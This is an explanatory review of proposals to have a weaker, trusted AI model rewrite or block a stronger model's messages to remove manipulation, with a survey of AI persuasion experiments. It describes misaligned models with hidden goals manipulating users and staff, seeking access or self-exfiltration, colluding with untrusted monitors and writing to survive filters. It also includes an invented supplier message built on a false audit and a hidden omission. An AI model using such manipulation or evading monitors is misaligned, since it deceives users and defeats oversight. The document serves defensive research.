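# Can a weaker AI model remove manipulation from a stronger model's output?

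## What is the proposal, and what would count as success?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now advise people on purchases, medical questions, hiring and much else. A model may also steer the people it advises, because a company pays to have a product mentioned, because whoever deployed the model gave it a hidden goal, or because training left it with aims its developers never intended. One proposed protection is to pass each message through a second AI model before the reader sees it. The second model is less capable than the adviser, but people have better reason to trust it. It is meant to remove the manipulation and keep the useful content.

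A strong model writes an answer, and an intermediary, which is a weaker model, rewrites, shortens, checks or blocks it. The reader sees only what the intermediary passes on. Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their biases or pressing on their incentives.

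Two 2025 papers reached the idea from different starting points. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, May 2025) considered chatbots that earn money by working paid promotion into their answers. Wu and Bao suggested passing such an answer through a separate, ad-free model that removes the marketing. In another version, the user collects answers to the same question under different user profiles, and a smaller ad-free model keeps only what the answers have in common. Wu and Bao tested neither version and doubted the simpler one, because a paid recommendation can look exactly like real advice.

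*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, July 2025) considers a more serious case. A model used inside the company that built it has aims contrary to the company's, and it persuades employees to give it more access or even to copy it to an outside server. The paper's proposals belong to AI control, the branch of AI safety that looks for ways to use a capable model safely even if it has bad intentions.

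### An example message

A purchasing manager asks a strong model which of two suppliers should provide pump seals for the coming year. The model has read both suppliers' files. It replies:

> You clearly know this market better than most buyers, so you will already see where this is heading. Go with supplier A, and sign today, because an offer like this won't last. A charges 6% less per seal than supplier B and delivers in four days, while B takes nine. A has made pump seals for twelve years, and its factory passed an independent safety audit last spring.

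The claims about price, delivery and experience are true, but the audit never took place. A's offer stands until the end of next month, so the manager doesn't have to decide today. The manager's pumps move hot water, and the message leaves out returns data in the files showing that A's seals fail in hot water three times as often as B's. Misleading someone with true statements, as the message does with price, delivery and experience, is called paltering.

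The example is invented, but researchers have produced similar commercial steering in real models. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve language models. A thirty-token request from the user (a token is a word or part of a word) removed the sponsorship effect in all twelve, although recommendations of harmful sponsored products remained a problem. That remedy depends on the recommending model following the user's request, which a model with its own reasons for favouring supplier A might not do.

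An intermediary could do four things with the message. It could paraphrase it, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. This would remove the compliment, and the manager would read that A is cheaper, faster, experienced and audited. It could summarise the message, perhaps as "A, on price and delivery", which would also determine which points the manager sees. It could check the claims, for instance by requesting the auditor's report from the strong model. Or it could veto the message, in which case the manager would get nothing or the strong model would have to write another answer.

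These operations can be combined. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a monitor that reads every message and sends only the suspicious ones on for paraphrasing or questioning, since questioning every claim would take too many resources. They also propose having a weaker model delete personal details about employees from the strong model's memory that it could use for flattery or blackmail. Any combination has to cover every channel between the strong model and the people it talks to. A filter on the chat window protects very little if the manager can also reach the strong model through an unfiltered coding tool.

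### Why the intermediary is the weaker model

The proposal gives the editing to a weaker model because the strongest model available is the one whose motives are in doubt, and a second copy of it might share those motives. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore separate trusted monitors from untrusted ones. A trusted monitor is a weaker model that its users assume cannot scheme on its own or collude with the model it watches. An untrusted monitor is another copy of the strong model, or a model about as capable, and its users must first test it on messages set aside for that purpose to make sure it is really trying. Checking is riskier still with an untrusted model, because the two models exchange messages and could use them to coordinate. The paper leaves how to prevent such collusion as an open problem.

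An intermediary that is "trusted" in this sense can still be fooled. Even with no aims of its own, a weak model can pass on a false claim that it cannot recognise, or miss an implication that the strong model has seen. Its weakness makes it safe to use but also limits what it can do. Separate tests are needed to find how far ahead the strong model can be before the arrangement fails.

### Which kinds of manipulation a paraphrase could reach

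Dassanayake and colleagues classify manipulation by how it works. Incentivisation changes what the target stands to gain or lose. It is called inducement when it relies on rewards, as in bribery, and coercion when it relies on threats, as in blackmail. Persuasion, which they define more narrowly than above, changes beliefs or values through argument and rhetoric. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons that at least appear valid, while non-rational persuasion exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases. Deception leads the target to a false belief, either explicitly through false statements or implicitly by omitting contrary evidence.

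Researchers disagree about whether rational persuasion belongs in this scheme. Dassanayake and colleagues include it because a model with harmful aims can pursue them with respectable-looking arguments. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that separates rational persuasion from manipulation. The disagreement matters for a filter because few readers would want one that removes good arguments along with bad ones.

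Dassanayake and colleagues expect paraphrasing to work best against non-rational persuasion, where the influence lies in how the message presents its information. They expect it to be very ineffective against inducement, rational persuasion and deception, because these work through the meaning of a message, which a good paraphrase preserves. They do not mention coercion here, but a paraphrase preserves a threat as easily as an offer. The prediction applies to the supplier message as follows.

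| Part of the message | Kind of manipulation | Expected effect of a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Compliment on the manager's knowledge | Non-rational persuasion | Removes most of it |
| "Sign today" | Mixed: pressure, plus a false impression about the offer | Softens the pressure, may keep the false impression |
| Price, delivery time, experience | Rational persuasion | Little or none |
| The audit | Explicit deception | Little or none |
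| Silence about the returns data | Deception by omission | None |

They put more hope in questioning as a defense against deception. A strong model that invented the audit may struggle to back it up when the intermediary asks for details. Omission is harder to counter, because the intermediary would need access to the returns data and would need to notice that the message leaves them out.

All of this is reasoning from definitions, and the paper acknowledges that it offers no data on any of its protocols. Paraphrasing alone would remove much of the persuasive force of AI messages if that force came mostly from flattery and pressure, but little of it if it came mainly from factual claims. Only experiments can determine where that force comes from.

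The proposal also depends on assumptions about the strong model. Rewriting every message makes most sense if manipulation is hard to detect, since otherwise the intermediary could block the bad messages and leave the rest alone. The influence has to build up gradually over ordinary conversation. If a few words could distort a person's judgement the way an optical illusion distorts vision, a single slip by the intermediary would be enough. Dassanayake and colleagues regard all contact as dangerous by default if a model could bring most people to any view within one conversation. The proposal assumes, too, that someone the model has won over cannot win over colleagues as effectively as the model can. Otherwise, one leak could spread through a whole organisation. Finally, developers would have to avoid training the strong model on readers' reactions to the rewritten text, because that would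 reward whatever persuasion gets through the rewrite.

### Measuring success

An intermediary can fail by letting the influence through or by throwing the help away, so judging it takes two measures. The share removed describes the protection:

share removed = 1 − (persuasive effect with the intermediary ÷ persuasive effect without it)

Usefulness kept describes the cost. It compares how well readers do their task with the filtered output and with the original, counting only the improvement over having no AI help at all:

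usefulness kept = gain from the filtered output ÷ gain from the original output

An intermediary should be judged on both how much of the persuasive effect it removes and how much of the usefulness it keeps. Deleting every message would remove 100% of the persuasive effect but keep none of the usefulness, while passing every message on unchanged would keep all of the usefulness but remove none of the persuasive effect.

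The figures in this worked example come from simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, in which a language model played the person making the decision. The protection was a model that sent private warnings but did not edit anything. By their adjusted estimates, a manipulating model got its way in 32.2% of conversations without the warnings and 7.4% with them, so the share removed is 1 − 7.4/32.2, or 77%. When the adviser was honest, the simulated person reached the right decision 93.0% of the time without warnings and 82.3% with them, so usefulness kept is 82.3/93.0, or 88%.

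Both results are too simple, because they ignore what the simulated people would have decided with no adviser. Suppose 5% would have picked the manipulator's option anyway and half would have found the right answer unaided. Subtracting these baselines raises the share of manipulation removed to 1 − 2.4/27.2, or 91%, and lowers the share of usefulness kept to 32.3/43.0, or 75%. Leaving them out understates both how much manipulation a protection removes and how much usefulness is lost.

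The baseline may also not be zero. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared talking to an AI with reading flip cards. On health topics, people who talked to a model with no explicit instruction to steer them were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. Explicit steering made people more likely to reverse their belief.

Chandler's *TruthBot* uses nearly the same pair of measures to evaluate a related protection, in which an honest model answers the user's question alongside a possibly manipulative one. Across six combinations of models, all with simulated users, the honest answers removed between 30% and 128% of the manipulation. The 128% comes from a combination in which users ended up closer to the truth than they had started, even though the other model was pushing them away from it. Chandler measures helpfulness by how far beliefs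 move towards the better-supported position. This is narrower than success at a task, because a purchasing manager could end up with more accurate beliefs about suppliers in general and still order the wrong seals.

Wu and Bao count a cleaned answer as a success if it matches, or nearly matches, what the model would have written without the sponsor's material. This is a sensible target for advertising, because someone with access to the system can run the model without the advertisement and compare the answers. If a model's aims come from its own training, there is no advertisement to remove and so no clean answer to compare with. Success then has to be measured by the effect on readers instead.

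The share removed is also flawed because it counts fair persuasion together with unfair. If supplier A were the better choice, an intermediary that talked the manager out of it would still score well on this measure. Usefulness kept would show the damage, but only in experiments where the researchers know which choice is right.

### The nearest experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have let a weaker model rewrite or block a stronger AI persuader's messages before people read them. The closest is a study by Wachowiak and colleagues, who gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant access, which strategy to pitch to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, had a hidden goal. For some participants, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the conversation and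 privately warned them when it detected manipulation.

The manipulative assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warnings and 30.4% with them, a reduction of about 54% before adjusting for any baseline. Honest assistants' success also fell, by 8.6 percentage points. The warnings worked best in the investment task, where a broker pushed a fund with high fees much as the strong model pushes supplier A. The manipulator's success fell by 45 percentage points in that task, but by only 19 in the hiring task, which was not statistically significant.

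These results show that a weaker model can notice enough to help people, at least across a gap of about one model generation. They do not transfer directly to an intermediary that edits messages. An editor could remove the flattery and the false audit, which a warned reader still sees. But a warning gives the reader a reason to doubt the whole message, including what it leaves out, while an edited message may look trustworthy even if its worst omission remains. Wachowiak and colleagues are unsure how much of the effect came from the content of the warnings and how much from the mere presence of a watcher.

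A larger study found a stronger effect under easier conditions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. One group saw labels naming the manipulative tactics in each reply, with explanations available on request. That group's beliefs moved 3.30 points towards the model's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.30 points in the group without labels, a reduction of 78%. However, the labels came from the manipulating model's own plan, which a real intermediary could not read. When the researchers used a separate language model to detect the tactics instead, its agreement with two human annotators was barely above chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

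*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used a model to rewrite arguments, though for a different purpose. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, add emotion to existing arguments or remove it, and then tested the results on people. In a sample of the rewrites, content preservation averaged 4.5 on a scale where 4 means the same claims with minor differences and 5 means identical content in a different tone. So a model can change an argument's tone and keep nearly all its content, which in the supplier message would include the false audit.

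## Which parts of an AI's message change people's minds?

An intermediary can change a message's tone while removing almost nothing useful, for example by dropping the compliment to the purchasing manager and softening "sign today". But the manager asked for information such as price, delivery time and the factory's safety record. That information is also persuasive, and the intermediary can't remove it without making the answer less helpful.

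Several large experiments help separate the effect of wording from that of content. Researchers had language models argue with people under different instructions, such as to use no facts or to be brief, and measured how far people's views moved. The evidence is indirect because the persuading model wrote every version itself, with no second model editing it. The results could therefore understate or overstate how much persuasion an intermediary would remove. A model that must persuade in fifty words will choose the fifty that work best, whereas an intermediary shortening the same message would not be selecting for persuasiveness and might remove more of the effect. But a strong model that expects an intermediary can write so that the persuasive part survives, which no model in these experiments had reason to do.

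### Taking out the facts, or everything but the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Just the Facts*. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it, give their reasons and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it over several messages, and they rated their belief again. In the baseline version, the model argued with reasons and evidence. Each other version changed one feature of the model's instructions or of what participants knew about the conversation. The first experiment had 1,290 participants.

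The table gives the average fall in belief and the share of the baseline's fall that was removed, treating the baseline as the unprotected message. A negative share means belief fell further than in the baseline.

| Version | Fall in belief (points) | Share removed | Share removed, less control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: argue with reasons and evidence | 10.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 | −7% | −8% |
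| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 | −27% | −31% |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 | −9% | −10% |
| Participants know the model wants to persuade them | 9.1 | 17% | 19% |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 65% | 75% |

This experiment had no control group, so the last column subtracts 1.4 points from every row. That is how much belief fell among people who chatted with GPT-5.2 about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, in a second experiment with 903 participants. The adjustment is approximate because the two experiments used different models and participants.

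Only the instruction to avoid facts clearly weakened the effect, reducing it to between a quarter and a third of its original size. The model still told participants that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Specific factual claims dropped from about 13 per conversation to 0.7, while attempts to build rapport stayed at the baseline level.

The instruction to inform comes closest to what a paraphrasing intermediary is meant to achieve. GPT-4o rated the opening messages on persuasive strategies. The informing model's messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport and common ground than those of the model that openly tried to persuade, but did not differ significantly on facts and evidence. Belief fell just as far with the informing model. Taken at face value, this means that removing the warmth and the open effort to persuade did not weaken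 the effect.

The experiment was too small to establish that precisely. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. After adjusting for initial beliefs, the plausible range for the informing version runs from removing about a third of the effect to increasing it by about 45%. A change of tone could therefore have removed a useful fraction of the effect without the experiment detecting it. It probably did not remove most of the effect, since Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that each version, other than the one without facts, kept at least half the baseline effect.

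Their analysis of individual conversations was consistent with the comparison between versions. Belief fell further when the opening message scored higher on facts and evidence (4.9 points per standard deviation) or on sources and experts (3.2 points). Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy showed no clear relationship with belief change. These are correlations, but Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern experimentally during election seasons in Canada and Poland. Chatbots that were prevented from using facts and evidence lost more than half their persuasive power, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

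The model in *Just the Facts* was arguing against false beliefs, so it had plenty of true evidence to draw on. A manipulative model may have less. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its efforts to promote conspiracy theories.

### How much the quantity of information matters

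If a message persuades mostly through its facts, an intermediary might weaken it by passing on fewer of them. The best evidence on the number of facts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three dealt with British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a human or an AI, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

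The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by supplying information. The human persuaders ranged from untrained volunteers to competitive debate champions, and most of them could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
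| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructed to supply information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. None of the 275 volunteers and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI average.

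Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies reduced its persuasive effect to the level of the coached debaters. The researchers told the models to write messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each reply by an average of 92 seconds. Average message length fell from 294 words to 55. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, although the conversations had almost as many turns as before. The AI's effect, about 14 points in this comparison, fell by 4.2 points.

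Shortening the message removed 4.2/13.9, or about 30%, of its persuasive effect, even though the reader received only about a fifth of the words and a third of the claims. An intermediary that cut the supplier message this heavily would probably also make it less useful to the manager, though the experiment did not measure usefulness.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. If length produced the reduction, the intermediary would have to edit messages, but if speed did, it could hold each message for a minute and a half and leave the content unchanged. Speed could plausibly matter because a wait gives people time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave readers less opportunity to evaluate and answer what they read.

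Participants' ratings of their partners favour the explanation based on information. Under the limits, scores for argument strength and for how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each, while scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6 to 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the humans alone and among the AI conditions alone, and claims predicted the effect better than word count did. Words expressing certainty, which a paraphrase could easily tone down, did not explain the AI's advantage, and the AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did.

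Counting only accurate claims lowered the figure from 89% to 75%, so false claims seem to have contributed to the effect. Participants were poor at spotting them, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The supplier's invented audit could be as persuasive as its real delivery times, and a reader would be unlikely to catch it unaided.

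It is still unclear why the number of claims matters, and an intermediary would need different edits depending on the reason. Each claim may add a little persuasion, in which case cutting claims at random would help. A longer list may instead be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing, and then random cuts would help only if they removed that argument. Readers may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items, in which case a short notice that the list is one-sided might do as much as deleting half of it.

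### Two results on length

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of brevity. In *Just the Facts*, the short version was, if anything, more persuasive than the baseline, while the limits on length and speed reduced the persuasive effect of Hackenburg's models by almost a third.

Differences in the size of the cuts explain most of the disagreement. The brief version in *Just the Facts* halved the words, from 1,226 to 588 per conversation, but cut claims by only a third, from 26.2 to 17.7. GPT-4 shortened its messages mainly by dropping rapport and rhetoric, and it kept most of its evidence. Hackenburg's models had to cut about two thirds of their claims.

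If persuasive effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, as in the analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues, then each halving reduces the effect by the same number of points. The fall from 37 claims to 12 is a drop of 1.13 in natural logarithms and reduced the effect by 4.2 points, or about 3.7 points per unit. The smaller cut, from 26.2 claims to 17.7, is a drop of 0.39, so by this rough calculation it should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. *Just the Facts* could not reliably detect a difference that small. A loss of 1.5 points is also at the very edge of the range consistent with its data for the brief version, so the two results are only just compatible.

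Other differences may account for the rest. The replies in *Just the Facts* still arrived at full speed, and the calculation assumes that speed had no effect. The topics also differed. Participants had stated their own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, so the model could aim its evidence at those reasons and may have needed only a few well-chosen facts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. A policy debate offers more lines of argument and no single reason to refute.

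Shortening a message is not enough to weaken it. A summary that keeps the strongest claims and drops the padding resembles the brief version in *Just the Facts*, which showed no sign of being less persuasive.

### Personal details, rhetoric and training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, compared other possible sources of persuasive power. It tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models were given one of eight instructions at random. The simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved people by 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more and the most of any instruction.

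Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening. Both depend heavily on manner, the part of a message that a paraphrase can most easily change. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

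Personalisation made messages only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party affiliation, or used a scoring model with all of this information to choose among candidate replies. On average these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than one point. An experiment by Argyle (2025) also found that neither personalised messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than a single generic message, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

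Dassanayake and colleagues propose deleting personal details from the strong model's memory. Given these results, the deletion would remove very little of the persuasive effect of ordinary political argument. It could still help defend against blackmail, or against a model that has learned over many conversations what a particular employee fears. The political experiments tested neither case. They also don't rule out that responding to what a person has just said makes a model more persuasive, since the models without personal data could still do that.

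The evidence on whether conversation adds to persuasion is mixed. If an intermediary allowed only one reply per question, the strong model could not answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message had about 71% of the effect of a full conversation with GPT-4o and 66% with GPT-4.5. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Argyle's experiment detected no loss. Limiting the exchange might therefore remove up to a third of the effect, but the single messages also contained less text than the conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

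Training made a larger difference than personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the one with the highest predicted effect was sent. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model.

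The selected replies contained only 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that explains about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest must have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps which claims the replies made or how they presented them. So a strong model that training has made persuasive could be hard to filter even if its messages are no longer than other models' messages.

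The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The false claims do not seem to have caused the gain. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and its persuasiveness did not rise significantly. Removing false claims would presumably weaken a message because fewer claims would remain, but any true, selective claims would still persuade people.

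Commercial models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. The share removed, when measured with one strong model, may therefore not hold for another.

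### What the reader brings to the message

Some of an AI's persuasive effect may come from outside the message, so editing the message can't remove it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

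An intermediary leaves that belief in place and could even strengthen it. A manager who knows that a trusted model has already checked the advice may see even less reason to argue with it. General trust in AI also had some influence in the conspiracy experiments, where each step up a seven-point trust scale was associated with about 2.1 points more belief change. But the change was still large among people with little trust in AI, so deference to AI does not account for most of it.

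### How long the effect lasts, and whether people act on it

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

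The decay of a persuasive effect protects people only if they have not yet acted. A purchasing manager who signs today has bought the seals, even if the manager's opinion of supplier A changes by next spring. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but participants had already made the first donations.

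Facts may also matter less for actions than for opinions. The model in the donation experiment gave facts about what a gift would achieve, but participants rated it furthest above the canvassers on getting them to plan their donation and on building up their commitment step by step. These ratings are participants' impressions, and people who felt convinced may have rated everything higher. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. "Sign today" might therefore influence a purchase more than similar language influences a policy debate, which would leave more influence for a paraphrase to remove. No experiment has yet separated the effect of such language from the effect of facts in a purchase decision.

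### From the laboratory to ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to have a conversation about the subject being studied. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. He assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

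Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

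Evidence from political campaigns is consistent with that. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters; only 1.7% of the voters replied. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

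A person asking for advice has already given their attention. The purchasing manager raises the subject of seals, reads the whole answer and probably has no settled opinion to defend. Employees who work with a strong model all day would likewise ask it about the decisions it might manipulate. Wachowiak and colleagues studied requests for help of this kind, and their manipulative assistants succeeded in most cases when nobody warned the participants. Kalla's result is reassuring about whether everyday use gradually shifts people's political opinions, but we can infer much less from it about advice that people request.

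It also shows how hard an intermediary would be to test in ordinary use. If an intermediary halved an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, an experiment would need more than 50,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that number. Researchers will probably have to measure the share of the effect that an intermediary removes in settings where the unfiltered effect is large.

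### Kinds of manipulation without a test

None of the persuaders in these studies could offer participants anything or threaten them, so the results don't cover bribery or blackmail. The studies also didn't test the effect of omission, because every model argued for one side and no version varied how much contrary evidence the model left out. Leaving out a fact like the seals' failure rate in hot water could therefore account for much of the persuasion without the studies detecting it.

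The evidence has a larger gap on relationships between users and chatbots. The laboratory conversations were between strangers and usually lasted less than 15 minutes. Kalla's experiment lasted eight weeks, but it tested hidden argument about one policy and did not show what would happen if a chatbot first made itself a confidant. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a longer randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. The trial measured users' well-being and how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot, which leaves open whether attached users are easier to steer.

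The short experiments suggest that flattery and similar appeals make a single argument little more persuasive, but a compliment every day for six months might make an employee reluctant to doubt the model at all. If it did, an intermediary would have to remove the compliments from the first day, long before any single message looked manipulative.

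## What does paraphrasing remove, and what survives it?

Paraphrasing changes less than the intermediary's other options. A careful paraphrase of the supplier message might read:

> Supplier A is the better choice, and its current offer is for a limited time. A charges 6% less per seal than supplier B and delivers in four days instead of nine. It has twelve years' experience with pump seals, and its factory passed an independent safety audit last spring.

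The paraphrase removes the compliment and replaces "sign today" with an accurate remark about timing, which could still hurry a manager who doesn't know when the offer ends. It repeats the invented audit unchanged and still doesn't mention hot water.

The paraphrase protects the manager only to the extent that the compliment and the pressure were persuasive, and in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs and policy debates, most of the persuasion seemed to come from the facts. Studies of rewritten text change the wording and keep the content roughly the same. They are closer to what an intermediary would do, because in several of them a model edits a finished text. But the texts came from journalists, politicians, propagandists and ordinary people, and none came from a strong model trying to steer its reader.

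### How the procedure works

The prompt can simply ask a model to paraphrase, but researchers who want a calmer text usually add conditions. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a system that tones down news reports. The system instructs GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to edit carefully, lower the emotional intensity, keep all facts, names and numbers, and add no opinions.

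Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, gave o3-mini, another OpenAI model, eight numbered rules for softening political headlines. The model could not add, delete or reorder facts, had to keep legitimate criticism, and could normally make no more than two edits per sentence. Such rules keep a careless editor from distorting an honest author's text, but they also preserve a dishonest author's false claims, such as the audit, because the intermediary may not delete anything presented as fact.

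A designer also has to decide whether the intermediary sees the reader's question. Feroz and Kunst's model received each headline on its own, which is enough to edit a headline, but advice is harder to edit without the question. For example, "Go with supplier A" answers a manager who asked which supplier to choose, but puts unwanted pressure on one who asked only about delivery times. An intermediary that reads the whole conversation could also notice flattery that builds up over many messages, even if each message is harmless by itself.

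The weaker model can paraphrase sentence by sentence, or it can extract the main points and write a new text from them. Paraphrasing by sentence keeps the original order and emphasis, so a message that opens with its recommendation and buries a drawback will still do so. Writing from extracted points discards that arrangement, but it leaves more for the weaker model to fill in, and the new text takes on more of that model's tendencies.

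### Checking that the meaning is the same

Embedding similarity is one of two common automatic tests. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The test then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is a rough guide, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they can score high despite having opposite meanings.

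An entailment test is stricter. A model trained on pairs of sentences decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) describes a system that replaces partisan or frightening phrases with more trustworthy-sounding ones, generating several versions and using such a test to keep the one that follows best from the original. Without the test, the system once turned "soft power" into "military strength", which is close to the opposite; with it, the system produced "diplomatic communication". Human judges rated how well the meaning survived at 3.30 out of 5 with the test and 3.00 without it. Rewrites by people with a background in argumentation and journalism scored 3.63.

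Inoshita's entailment test checks only whether the rewrite follows from the original. A rewrite that drops half the claims still passes, because the remaining claims follow from the original. Also testing whether the original follows from the rewrite would catch the loss.

Neither direction helps with deception, because both tests compare the rewrite with the strong model's message and not with the facts. The paraphrase above would pass with the false claim about the audit still in it. If the intermediary somehow knew the truth and wrote that no audit took place, the rewrite would fail as a contradiction. If it added a sentence about failures in hot water, that sentence would count as unsupported, because nothing in the original implies it. Rejecting every rewrite that fails the test would therefore rule out the two corrections the manager most needs.

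### Effects on the language

Models are good at making text sound less persuasive. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) took short texts from propaganda articles, clickbait, online debates, donation appeals and US presidential debates. GPT-4 and two open models, LLaMA3 and Mixtral, rewrote each text to be either more or less persuasive at about the same length. This gave 2,697 pairs.

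Three annotators compared each original with its rewrite, chose the text with more persuasive language, and marked the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. They could not call a tie. Pauli and colleagues turned the answers into scores from −3 to 3, where a positive score means the original was more persuasive, and averaged them. Agreement between annotators was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is fairly good for a subjective judgment. The annotators agreed more often about rewrites that toned down the persuasive language than about rewrites that heightened it.

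Pauli and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict these scores and used it to compare five language models on 200 new texts. All five reduced persuasive language when told to, and LLaMA3 reduced it most. A request to paraphrase that didn't mention persuasion also reduced it on average in all five. Human annotators confirmed this for LLaMA3 with a mean score of 1.13, where 1 means the original sounded marginally more persuasive than the paraphrase. The researchers had picked texts that were likely to be persuasive, so there was more to remove than there would be in the output of a strong model that already writes plainly.

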